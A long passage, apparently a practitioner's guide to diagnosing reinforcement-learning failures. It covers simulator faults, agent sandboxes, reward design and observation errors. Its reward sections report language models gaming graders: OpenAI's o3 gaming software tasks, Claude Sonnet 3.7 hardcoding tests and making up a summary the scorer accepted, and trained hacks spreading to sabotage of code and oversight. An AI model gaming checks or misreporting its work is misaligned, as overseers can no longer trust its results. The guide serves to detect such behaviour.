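| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents that scored nearly perfectly in the model did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The designers wanted the agents to survive in both, so the reward was not the cause.

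At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did. A random policy should therefore have survived almost to the step limit in the model. Comparing that with its 210 steps in the real game would have exposed the fault before any training. At higher temperatures the monsters do shoot, and a random policy may never find the movements that stop them, so this comparison can miss the fault. Finding out whether the trained agent's skill is genuine then requires testing it in the real game, or at least in a more accurate simulator.

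Raising the temperature made the flaws harder to exploit but did not correct them. It also made the model harder to learn in, and performance in the real game fell again at a temperature of 1.30.

### Testing a simulator against known physics

The most thorough recent method for finding physics faults uses invariants, which are relations that a correct simulator always satisfies. For example, cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for any angle θ. Many simulators report a joint's angle as its cosine and sine, so a tester can check whether the squares of the two numbers add up to 1. If a bug multiplies the cosine by 1.02, the total at θ = 0 is 1.0404, which reveals the error even if the tester doesn't know the correct angle.

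Other invariants are quantities that stay constant over time. When Acrobot swings freely with its motor off, its total energy should stay at its starting value. This energy is a polynomial in the six numbers in Acrobot's observation, so one can compute it at every step and check for drift.

The method of Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael has two stages. The first, screening, starts with a list of polynomials for the correct system and a log of states from the suspect simulator. For a polynomial p that should always equal zero, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1, it computes

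residual = RMS of p(x) ÷ RMS of ‖x‖ᵈ,

where x is the reported state, ‖x‖ its length as a vector, d the degree of p, and RMS the root mean square, a kind of average size. The division keeps polynomials with large terms from looking worse than others. For energy, the top of the fraction is instead the standard deviation along each trajectory. A statistical test then compares the residuals with those of a trusted reference system, and a polynomial whose residuals are clearly larger identifies the broken constraint.

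The second stage, attribution, looks for the wrong physical parameter. It searches the suspect data for the polynomial that is actually conserved, whose coefficients depend on masses, lengths and gravity. It then varies one parameter at a time, holding the others at their specified values, to see which one explains the coefficients. For example, if the second link's mass is 1.3 instead of the specified 1.0, energy computed with 1.0 drifts, but the polynomial recovered from the data fits a mass of 1.3. If no single parameter fits, the method reports that a wrong parameter can't explain the data.

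Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, a two-link arm that reaches for a target. Seven were wrong constants, two were errors in the forces, two were poor numerical settings and four were errors in the observations, which would count as observation faults under this report's criteria. Without noise, screening detected all 15, identified the right constraints each time and raised no alarm on two healthy systems. Attribution identified the correct constant for all seven parameter faults, with errors of about one part in ten million. It also applied to seven of the other faults and traced none of them to a constant.

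When the two systems started from different states, three general-purpose tests for differences between datasets each detected 10 to 12 of the 15 faults. All three raised a false alarm on a healthy Acrobot with a new seed. But when Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave one of these tests the residuals instead of the raw states, it identified the right constraints for 14 of the 15 faults. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which equations to check. A team that can write down a few of these equations may not need the more elaborate algebra.

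Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the study also compared 350 pairs of published software releases across 11 environments. Both releases in a pair received the same starting state and actions. All 275 pairs for classic control tasks matched to the last bit, and the 75 pairs that used MuJoCo showed no evidence of changed dynamics. On a chaotic double pendulum, 13 pairs drifted far apart, but their first steps differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gap then grew about tenfold every 32 to 42 steps. Rounding differences grow this way in chaotic systems, so comparisons of such systems should use the first few steps.

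The audit found a stale reading in Reacher, whose observation combines joint angles from the end of a simulation step with a fingertip position computed slightly earlier. The mismatch is around 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect results, but the equations are sensitive enough to reveal it when the data are clean. One extra call to update the positions removes the mismatch.

Noise weakens the method. With random errors of 0.001 in the observations, screening detected 12 of the 15 faults, and attribution identified the correct constant for only two of the seven. The simulator's numerical errors can also weaken it. Acrobot normally runs with a time step of 0.2 seconds, at which the computed energy drifts so much that screening missed even a 30% error in a link's mass. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, screening detected an error of 0.1%.

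The method also requires someone to supply the correct physics equations, and the search found none for Hopper and HalfCheetah, simulated robots whose feet repeatedly hit the ground. It can't detect environment faults that don't violate the laws of motion, such as a treasure that never registers as picked up.

### Sandboxes for language-model agents

For a language model that writes code or uses software, the environment is usually a sandbox with files, tools and a program that checks the result. The designer's specification normally implies that the model can't see the answers, that every attempt starts from the same state, and that a crash does not count as success.

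*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, guidelines for auditing tests of AI agents. The paper reports problems in the tasks or scoring of many benchmarks, which could distort estimates of performance by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to turn a true success rate of 20% into a reported 40%. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successful. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimation of performance by 33%.

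These figures concern evaluation, where a fault makes an agent look better or worse than it is. In training, the same fault can change what the agent learns. If a bug gives a reward of 1 to attempts that crash the checker, GRPO treats them like correct answers, so training makes crashes more common while the reward curve rises.

Testing every task with an agent that does nothing will find tasks that wrongly count an empty response as a success. The agent should pass only where doing nothing is the right answer, and even those tasks should be checked again. If it passes any other task, the fault is in the environment if a crash or a default setting let the response through, and in the reward if the checking rule itself accepts it.

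The sandbox may leak the expected answer through a leftover file or log that the model can read. To check for this, a team can put a unique random string next to each stored answer and search everything the model's tools return for that string. It can also replace a few expected answers with wrong ones. If the model gives one of these wrong answers, it has probably found the stored copy, because it is unlikely to have reached that answer by solving the problem.

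If the sandbox isn't fully reset between tasks, one attempt can affect the score of the next. An attempt that installs a missing package or leaves a finished file behind may let the next one pass without doing any work. An attempt can also damage the sandbox, so that later correct answers fail. To find either problem, a team can replay the same recorded attempts in a different order, and then replay each in a new sandbox. If an attempt's score depends on what ran before it, the reset is incomplete.

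### Ruling out an environment fault

The checks differ in how much they can rule out. Passing one excludes only the kind of fault that it would have exposed.

| Check | What a pass makes unlikely | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move each control by hand and run a random policy | Controls that do nothing or have the wrong scale | Faults that need skill to reach |
| Run a script for many episodes in one copy | An impossible task or an incomplete reset on the script's route | Faults elsewhere |
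| Replay the same actions in fresh and used copies | State left over from earlier episodes | Errors present in both copies |
| Print targets for a timeout and a true ending | Confusion between the two | Wrong conditions for ending an episode |
| Set alarms for invalid numbers and forbidden positions | The impossible states that the rules describe | States that nobody thought to forbid |
| Check known equations, with a smaller time step if needed | Wrong constants and poor integration | Faults in game rules, rewards and resets |
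| Run the trained agent in the real system or a better simulator | Skill that depends on a simulator error | Errors that both systems share |
| Submit empty answers and reference solutions to a sandbox | A checker that accepts nothing or rejects correct work | Leaked answers |

An environment fault can easily look like a reward fault, as it did with Frizza's robot arm. The arm hovered near the cube and never lifted it, which suggested that the reward for getting close was too large. Frizza added a reward for closing the gripper near the cube, adjusted how sharply the rewards rose with distance and height, and changed their weights. But the agent could not control the gripper at first, and the cube was too large for it. Later, the gripper's detailed shape let its fingers sink into the cube without gripping it firmly, and overly stiff actuators made the arm shake.

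A manual test was more informative than the reward changes. Frizza operated the arm without a learning agent and still could not pick up the cube, so a better reward could not have solved the problem. Replacing the gripper's shape with simple boxes and changing the friction settings gave it a proper grip, and softer actuators reduced the shaking. The agent then learned the task and did best with the original rewards. Frizza called the reward changes "red herrings", though the extra reward for closing the gripper had helped investigate why the agent never closed it.

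When an agent instead earns a high return from an unwanted trick, the test is to correct the environment and replay the trick. If the trick no longer earns a high return once the ramp stops at the wall or the fireball keeps coming, the environment was at fault. If it still earns more than the intended behaviour, the reward also needs attention.

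## Checking the reward

A program can compute a reward exactly as its designer wrote it and still give the highest reward to the wrong behaviour. Debugging the simulator won't reveal this, because nothing in it is broken. Finding the fault requires comparing the behaviour it rewards most with the behaviour the designer wanted.

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says the company included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill because it assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing. Instead, the trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into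 other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

### When circling beats finishing

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each target is worth 10 points and a circuit of the lagoon takes 15 seconds and hits three targets. The race takes 120 seconds and passes 20 targets, so finishing earns 200 points. Circling for the same 120 seconds earns 240, or 20% more. In general, circling wins when

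cT ÷ k > F,

where c is the points per circuit, k the seconds per circuit, T the length of the episode and F the points for racing to the finish.

A bonus of just over 40 points for finishing is enough only if the boat has to stop after 120 seconds. If the time limit is 300 seconds, circling earns 600 points and the bonus has to exceed 400. With no time limit and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, circling is worth about 184 points at the start and the race about 113 before the bonus, so the bonus has to be about 240. A bonus tuned for short episodes can therefore stop working if someone later makes the episodes longer.

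The formula also shows why nobody can judge a reward without considering its environment. If the targets stayed down once hit, circling would earn 30 points and then nothing. Dharna and colleagues think the layout of the course mattered too, and that the agent probably would not have learned to circle without the lagoon. The fault is still in the reward, as with the regrowing StarCraft shields.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

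Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed shaping reward, one that encourages progress towards a goal but changes which behaviour is best. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a smaller example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. The move into the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each earlier move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't penalize driving away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

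The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is, and pays the agent only for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the bicycle's four positions and no discounting, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. The round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything to the reward.

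To see why this works in general, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The agent collects γⁱΦ(sᵢ) on entering each intermediate state and pays back the same amount on leaving it. Everything cancels except the two ends:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every episode from the same start by the same amount, so it doesn't change how policies rank, and the agent can't raise its return by collecting shaping reward in a loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward needs this form to be safe, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

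The guarantee fails if the final potential isn't zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers nearly every discount factor in use.

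The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. An earlier proposal, to leave out the shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because the potential of the second-to-last state then fails to cancel, and this potential can also differ between endings. Grześ also sets the potential to zero when episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, because he assumes that the learning code counts no value after the stop. Code that bootstraps at timeouts does count later value, so it should keep the state's actual potential there and use zero only at true endings.

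A quick way to catch mistakes in shaping code is to run any policy, even a random one, for many complete episodes from the same start and record each return with and without the shaping rewards. The return with shaping minus the return without it should be −Φ(s₀) every time. If the difference varies between episodes, the shaping can change which behaviour is best. This test does not check the original reward. If circling a lagoon already gave a higher return than racing, it still will under correct shaping.

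### What makes a reward hackable

Some people use "reward hacking" only for exploiting a reward during training, and others use it for exploiting any evaluation at any time (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*). In that paper, an action counts as a hack if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it.

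Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of the reward itself. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and J₂(π) its return under the proxy that the agent trains on. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

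In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another set but a lower true reward.

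That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the second proxy and is worth 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the set of policies includes some policy and every small variation in its action probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

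The theorem implies that almost any simplified reward misranks some pair of policies, but not that training will find them. The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts harmless cases. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but a dishwashing robot won't find that policy. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also show that any reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies.

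*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares this definition with one by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), which is more useful for diagnosis. Under their definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, the reference could be the model before reinforcement learning, so a team can estimate whether training has made the model worse. The drawback is that an agent can exploit a loophole and still beat a poor reference, as a boat that circles could if the reference boat only drifted.

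### Stronger agents and weak rewards

A better learning algorithm can expose a faulty reward that a worse one never exploited. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested this with nine wrong rewards in four environments. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured an aim by the wrong quantity, and some measured it over only part of the situation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents' neural networks grew more capable, and in four of those five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

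Later results with language models are more mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found something like a threshold in its training environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked the reward 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, did so 45% to 50% of the time. But *SpecBench* (2026), which gives coding agents long projects, found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on public tests and on held-out ones, though none had a gap of zero.

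These findings don't necessarily conflict. An agent needs some skill to find a trick, but with more skill it can often do the task without one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this explanation, since hacking became more common as the task got harder across most of the games and the five models it tested. The gap in *SpecBench* may also reflect poor engineering as much as cheating, because a weak model's program can pass simple public tests and then fail when its parts have to work together.

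Training affects how often a model exploits its reward, apart from the model's size. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In every pair, the trained model exploited the settings more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training had been on code. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since before training a few of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. Exploit rates rose for all six models tested, but the error bars overlapped for three.

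A capable model does not necessarily exploit its reward. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks without any recorded exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. A team that replaces its model should therefore test the reward again, whether it expects more exploits or fewer.

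### Game scores and human judges

Designers often write a score by hand because success is too rare to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player has to bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. An untrained agent will practically never do this. Dharna and colleagues write that agents usually train on the game score instead, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In the NetHack Challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

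A reward based on a single number can also fail when it leaves out part of the goal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block upside down. A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. People easily forget conditions like these because they would never think of violating them.

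Human judges can reward only what they see. In a 2017 experiment, people compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip in which it looked closer to grasping an object. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. Because the clips showed the scene from only one angle, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

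In a system like this, the judges may approve of bad behaviour, or the reward model may fail to learn what the judges approve of. Showing the judges the highest-scoring episodes again distinguishes these faults. If they still approve, they need a better view, and collecting more judgements from the same angle would only reinforce the mistake. If they disapprove, the reward model needs more examples of that behaviour.

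### Tests and models as graders

For language models that write code, the grader is often a set of tests. These tests can be loose enough to pass a wrong program or strict enough to fail a correct one, and either flaw can teach a model to cheat.

Strict tests are common. SWE-bench measures how well models fix real problems in software projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, a fix must pass tests that failed before and must not break tests that passed before. OpenAI created the Verified version partly because many of the original tests were too specific or unrelated to the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that the tests in this version still rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of those, which is at least 16%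 of the whole benchmark.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict and others too vague or misleading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because a leak let some models copy solutions from the projects' histories.

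These audits concerned evaluation, but the same tests would do more harm as a training reward. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem whose tests reject every honest solution, and one answer passes because it contains the expected outputs. Under GRPO, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. An advantage of +3.87 is more than twice what a correct answer gets in a group where four of the 16 succeed.

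*EvilGenie* (2025) found evidence that broken problems encourage cheating. In nine of its programming problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the instructions. Models cheated much more often on these problems, some of which were very hard to pass without hardcoding the answers or changing the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this defect to evaluate models. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and has a language model alter the tests so that they conflict with the instructions. One method changes the expected output of a single test. The other duplicates a test with a different expected output, so that the tests contradict each other. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so a pass shows that the model followed the tests instead, without a judge having to infer its motives. *EvilGenie* points out that it is debatable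 what a model should do when the tests and the instructions disagree. A pass therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, but it does show what a reward based on those tests would reinforce.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used a similar coding task with one incorrect test. Letting a model give up, or telling it outright not to exploit the flaw, made exploits much rarer but didn't eliminate them. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

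The same behaviour appears outside purpose-built tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had gamed software tasks, including ones that measured how fast its code ran. Anthropic has said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code for particular test cases at least partly because training had rewarded it for doing so. In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reinforcing hacks made models more likely to sabotage code and oversight. This suggests that the damage can spread beyond the task, and it raises the separate question of whether the models had learned to seek reward as a goal.

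When no test can check an answer, a reward model often grades it. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open-source reward models pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one written to exploit the grader. Overall, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some results for particular tricks were much worse, and one model preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of the pairs that tested "hedge stripping". Larger models weren't reliably better, since the one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of trick.

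A policy trained against that grader would learn to strip hedges, which the grader misses, rather than use the tricks it catches. A grader's accuracy on its worst category is therefore a better indicator of the risk of reward hacking than its average accuracy.

### Four ways to test a reward

Comparing the reward for a scripted policy with the reward for the unwanted behaviour is still the fastest test. For CoastRunners, comparing the scores from a clean race and two minutes in the lagoon would have exposed the problem. However, someone has to think of the unwanted behaviour first. Even if the script outscores every alternative the team has tried, there may be a trick nobody has imagined, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that some misranked policies almost certainly exist. The test is worth repeating whenever the agent starts doing something new.

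Splitting the reward into components can reveal a trick that the total hides. These invented numbers are the average points per episode for an agent like the NetHack campers:

| Source of points | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Killing monsters | 150 | 900 |
| Collecting gold | 50 | 60 |
| Reaching deeper levels | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 1,060 |

The total looks like steady progress, but the agent is going less deep than before. Splitting the reward into components doesn't help when the intended behavior and the exploit earn the same component, as with the Lego block, or when the reward is only pass or fail.

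A held-out measure of intended performance is the best protection against tricks that nobody predicted. The measure can be the number of races finished, the deepest level reached or a second set of tests. In *SpecBench*, nearly all the models did well on the public tests, and only the held-out tests separated good programs from bad ones. The measure is worth plotting beside the return throughout training, because both often rise at first. Skalse and colleagues describe runs in which the true reward then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising, so an early check might have found nothing wrong.

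The measure has to stay out of training. Keeping whichever version of the agent scores best on the held-out tests also optimizes for those tests, only more slowly. A measure can also share the reward's weakness. A second set of tests by the same author may contain the same mistaken expectation, and a second judge who watches the same camera will see the same false grasp. If the two scores differ, the agent may just be bad at the harder tests, so the gap doesn't prove that the reward is at fault.

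Finally, someone should read or watch the episodes with the highest returns, because a random sample can easily miss a rare trick. If 1% of 10,000 episodes use the trick, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. But if the trick always earns a higher return than playing as intended, the 50 episodes with the highest returns will all use it.

With a pass-or-fail reward, thousands of episodes get the same top return, so sorting by return no longer helps. Reading the episodes that passed but did badly on the held-out measure, or that passed in suspiciously few steps, is more useful. A reader can also be fooled, as the judges of the robot claw were. Language models sometimes state the trick outright in their written reasoning. When they don't, that proves little, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether trained models thought about their graders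 more or only wrote about them more.

### When no independent measure exists

For some tasks, the grader is the only measure of success. No objective test shows whether an answer is helpful or an essay is persuasive, and careful human judges may be too slow or expensive to use often. A rising reward could then mean that the answers are getting better or that the model is learning to score higher without improving them, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

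A team can find some faults in the reward by changing something that should not affect the grade and checking whether the grade changes. For example, it can add confident phrases to a wrong answer, pad a short answer, or show a judge the same robot grasp from the side. *HARVE*'s pairs work this way. The team can also mix a few deliberately impossible tasks into training and count how often the model earns a reward it can't have deserved. These checks find only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for.

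Experts can find other tricks by carefully reviewing a small sample of answers, but a small sample can't rule out rare ones. If they examine 100 high-scoring answers and find no trick, tricks could still occur in about 3% of such answers. That result is reassuring about the current model, but less so about further training, which can make a rare trick common.

Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting how far the policy can move or how hard it optimizes the reward, and validating the policy before deployment. These limits may stop the policy before it finds the worst loopholes, but they may also prevent some real improvement. Nobody can tell how much of the change they prevented was exploitation and how much was improvement without a measure independent of the reward, so it is usually worth setting up even a small one before starting a long run.

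## Checking what the agent observes

A learning algorithm can't use information it doesn't receive. If the environment and reward have passed their tests and a scripted policy that reads the true state still earns far more reward than the learned policy, the agent's inputs are the next thing to check. Checking them often takes minutes, while searching through the learning code can take weeks.

### How inputs fail

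| Kind | Example | How it harms the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No fish in the processed Seaquest frames | Situations that need different actions look the same |
| Wrong | A thermometer that reads 5°C too high | The agent acts correctly for a situation it isn't in |
| Stale | A camera image 0.1 seconds old in a car moving at 20 metres per second | The agent reacts to a position 2 metres back, so its corrections come late |
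| Badly scaled | One input in the thousands and another between 0 and 1 | The large input dominates the updates |
| Excessive | A light that comes on whenever the driver brakes | The agent relies on a cue that later stops working |

Badly scaled inputs make a network harder to train because plain gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If one input is around 1,000 and another around 0.5, the first one's weights change about 2,000 times as much. A step size small enough to keep those weights stable barely changes the others. Optimizers that give each weight its own step size reduce this problem but don't remove it.

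Excessive information is a less clear case of an observation fault, because the agent still receives everything the designer intended, uncorrupted. It counts as one when removing an input fixes the agent.

### Two rooms that look alike

Suppose each episode starts in one of two rooms, with equal probability. In room A the left door gives a reward of 1, in room B the right door does, and the wrong door ends the episode with nothing. The agent sees the same picture in both rooms. If it goes left with probability p, its average return is

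½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. A better algorithm, a larger network or a longer run can't change that. If a mark on the wall told the rooms apart, the agent could earn 1.

The limit is less obvious when the rooms are not equally common. If room A comes up 90% of the time, an agent that always goes left earns an average of 0.9, even though it fails every time in room B. Breaking down the success rate by true state reveals the failure.

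Changing the algorithm can raise the score without fixing the input. Suppose a wrong door now leaves the agent in the same room to try again. A trained Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-rated action will try the left door in room B forever. A policy that chooses at random gets out after two tries on average, and an agent that remembers its last try needs at most two. A developer who compared the Q-learning agent with the random policy might well blame Q-learning, although the task is hard because the mark is missing.

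### Finding the missing fish

The Seaquest bug created look-alike states of this kind. Converting an image to grey replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with their weighted sum, using weights of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose a fish has the colour (50, 150, 50) and the water around it is (50, 50, 150). With the right weights, the fish has a grey value of 110 and the water 60. If someone sets the green weight to 0.1 by mistake, both have a value of 35, and the fish can't be distinguished from the water.

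OpenAI found the real bug by looking at the images after processing. Gym, its environment library, has since included a "play" function that shows researchers the same observations the agent gets. The team tuned the agent's settings only after fixing bugs, and found that the exploration schedule had a huge effect. The final version reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million steps and to 1% over the next 24 million.

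### Normalization and its running averages

Normalization rescales each input so that it averages about 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1. The wrapper in Gymnasium keeps a running mean and variance of everything it has seen and computes

(x − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a thermometer's readings in training have a mean of 25°C and a variance of 4. A reading of 29°C then reaches the agent as (29 − 25) ÷ 2 = 2. After training, several mistakes can turn the same reading into something else:

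| What happens at test time | What the agent receives for 29°C |
|---|---|
| The wrapper uses the saved training statistics | 2 |
| A new wrapper uses its starting values, mean 0 and variance 1 | 29 |
| A new wrapper updates from scratch, and this is the first reading | About 0 |
| Two wrappers apply the training statistics one after the other | −11.5 |

Many wrappers also clip extreme values. The limit of 10 in Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* would turn the 29°C reading, and every other reading above 10°C, into 10, so the agent couldn't tell a cool room from a hot one.

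Double normalization happens in practice. In a 2021 GitHub issue, copied on Lightrun's website, an agent's test score was almost half its training score. A maintainer of the library noticed that the test environment seemed to normalize observations twice, and the developer soon reported that the code worked.

Another mistake is to let the normalization statistics keep updating after training, as Gymnasium does by default. Suppose an agent trained on 10,000 readings is then used in a room at around 35°C. With frozen statistics, 35°C is normalized to 5, which clearly indicates unusual heat. If the statistics keep updating, then after 10,000 hot readings the running mean is 30 and the variance is 29, so 35°C is normalized to 0.9, which indicates only slight warmth. If the agent had trained on a million readings, the same 10,000 hot readings would lower the value only to about 4.4, so the problem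 is worst after short training runs.

Stable-Baselines3's example fixes this by saving the normalization statistics with the agent, loading both together, and turning off updates to the statistics. To test the fix, a developer can save a raw observation and its normalized values, reload the agent and statistics in a new process, and see whether normalizing the observation again gives the same values.

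Every network that receives observations needs its input checked. In the Pong project described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, the observations went to two training loops, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and the reward model's loop did not normalize them. Inspecting only the policy's input would not have exposed the error.

### A thermometer that reads 5°C too high

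Whether a wrong input does harm can depend on when the error began. Rachum and colleagues' planned benchmark includes an agent that cools a data centre using a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Suppose the designer wants the room at 24°C, and the reward comes from a separate, accurate thermometer. If the error is present during training, the agent learns that the reward is highest when the sensor reads 29°C and holds it there, which keeps the room at 24°C.

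| Sensor in training | Sensor in deployment | Reading the agent holds | True temperature in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 24°C | 24°C |
| Correct | 5°C too high | 24°C | 19°C |
| 5°C too high | 5°C too high | 29°C | 24°C |
| 5°C too high | Correct | 29°C | 29°C |

A constant sensor error does no harm here if it is present throughout training and deployment, because no information is lost. A sensor that could not read above 25°C could do harm, because the agent could not tell higher temperatures apart. In the last row, a maintenance team that replaces the bad sensor makes a working agent fail, and the agent then needs retraining or a correction to its input.

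In the second row, a faulty sensor leads the agent to keep the room steadily at 19°C, as if it had learned to prefer cold rooms. This looks like goal misgeneralization, but a second thermometer would reveal the sensor error. Rachum and colleagues also plan to test an agent that is trained on summer weather and deployed in winter. That agent may also do badly, but a new sensor wouldn't help because none of its components are broken.

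If the reward also uses the faulty sensor, the agent learns to hold the reading at 24°C. It then keeps the room at 19°C even in training and still gets a perfect return. Because the error affects the reward as well as the observations, it counts as an environment fault.

### When more information makes an agent worse

The clearest evidence that observing too much can harm an agent comes from imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing the dashboard and the view through the windshield. In the recordings, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake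 for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road instead, and it drives well.

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. One version's input included the expert's previous action. For the other, they replaced that action with random noise or, in the Atari games, left it out of the image. Both versions predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, but the version given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

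Wang and colleagues trained driving networks with and without a history of the car's positions. The network with the history predicted held-out driving data better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other network did and had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. A good score on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are suitable.

Reinforcement learning gives some protection because the agent acts during training, and one that waited for the brake light before braking would crash and lose reward. But this only helps with cues that fail during training. *CIVIL* (2025), another study of imitation, gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee with a bowl always beside the cup. The robot may track the bowl instead of the cup, and a reward would not correct this as long as the bowl stayed beside the cup.

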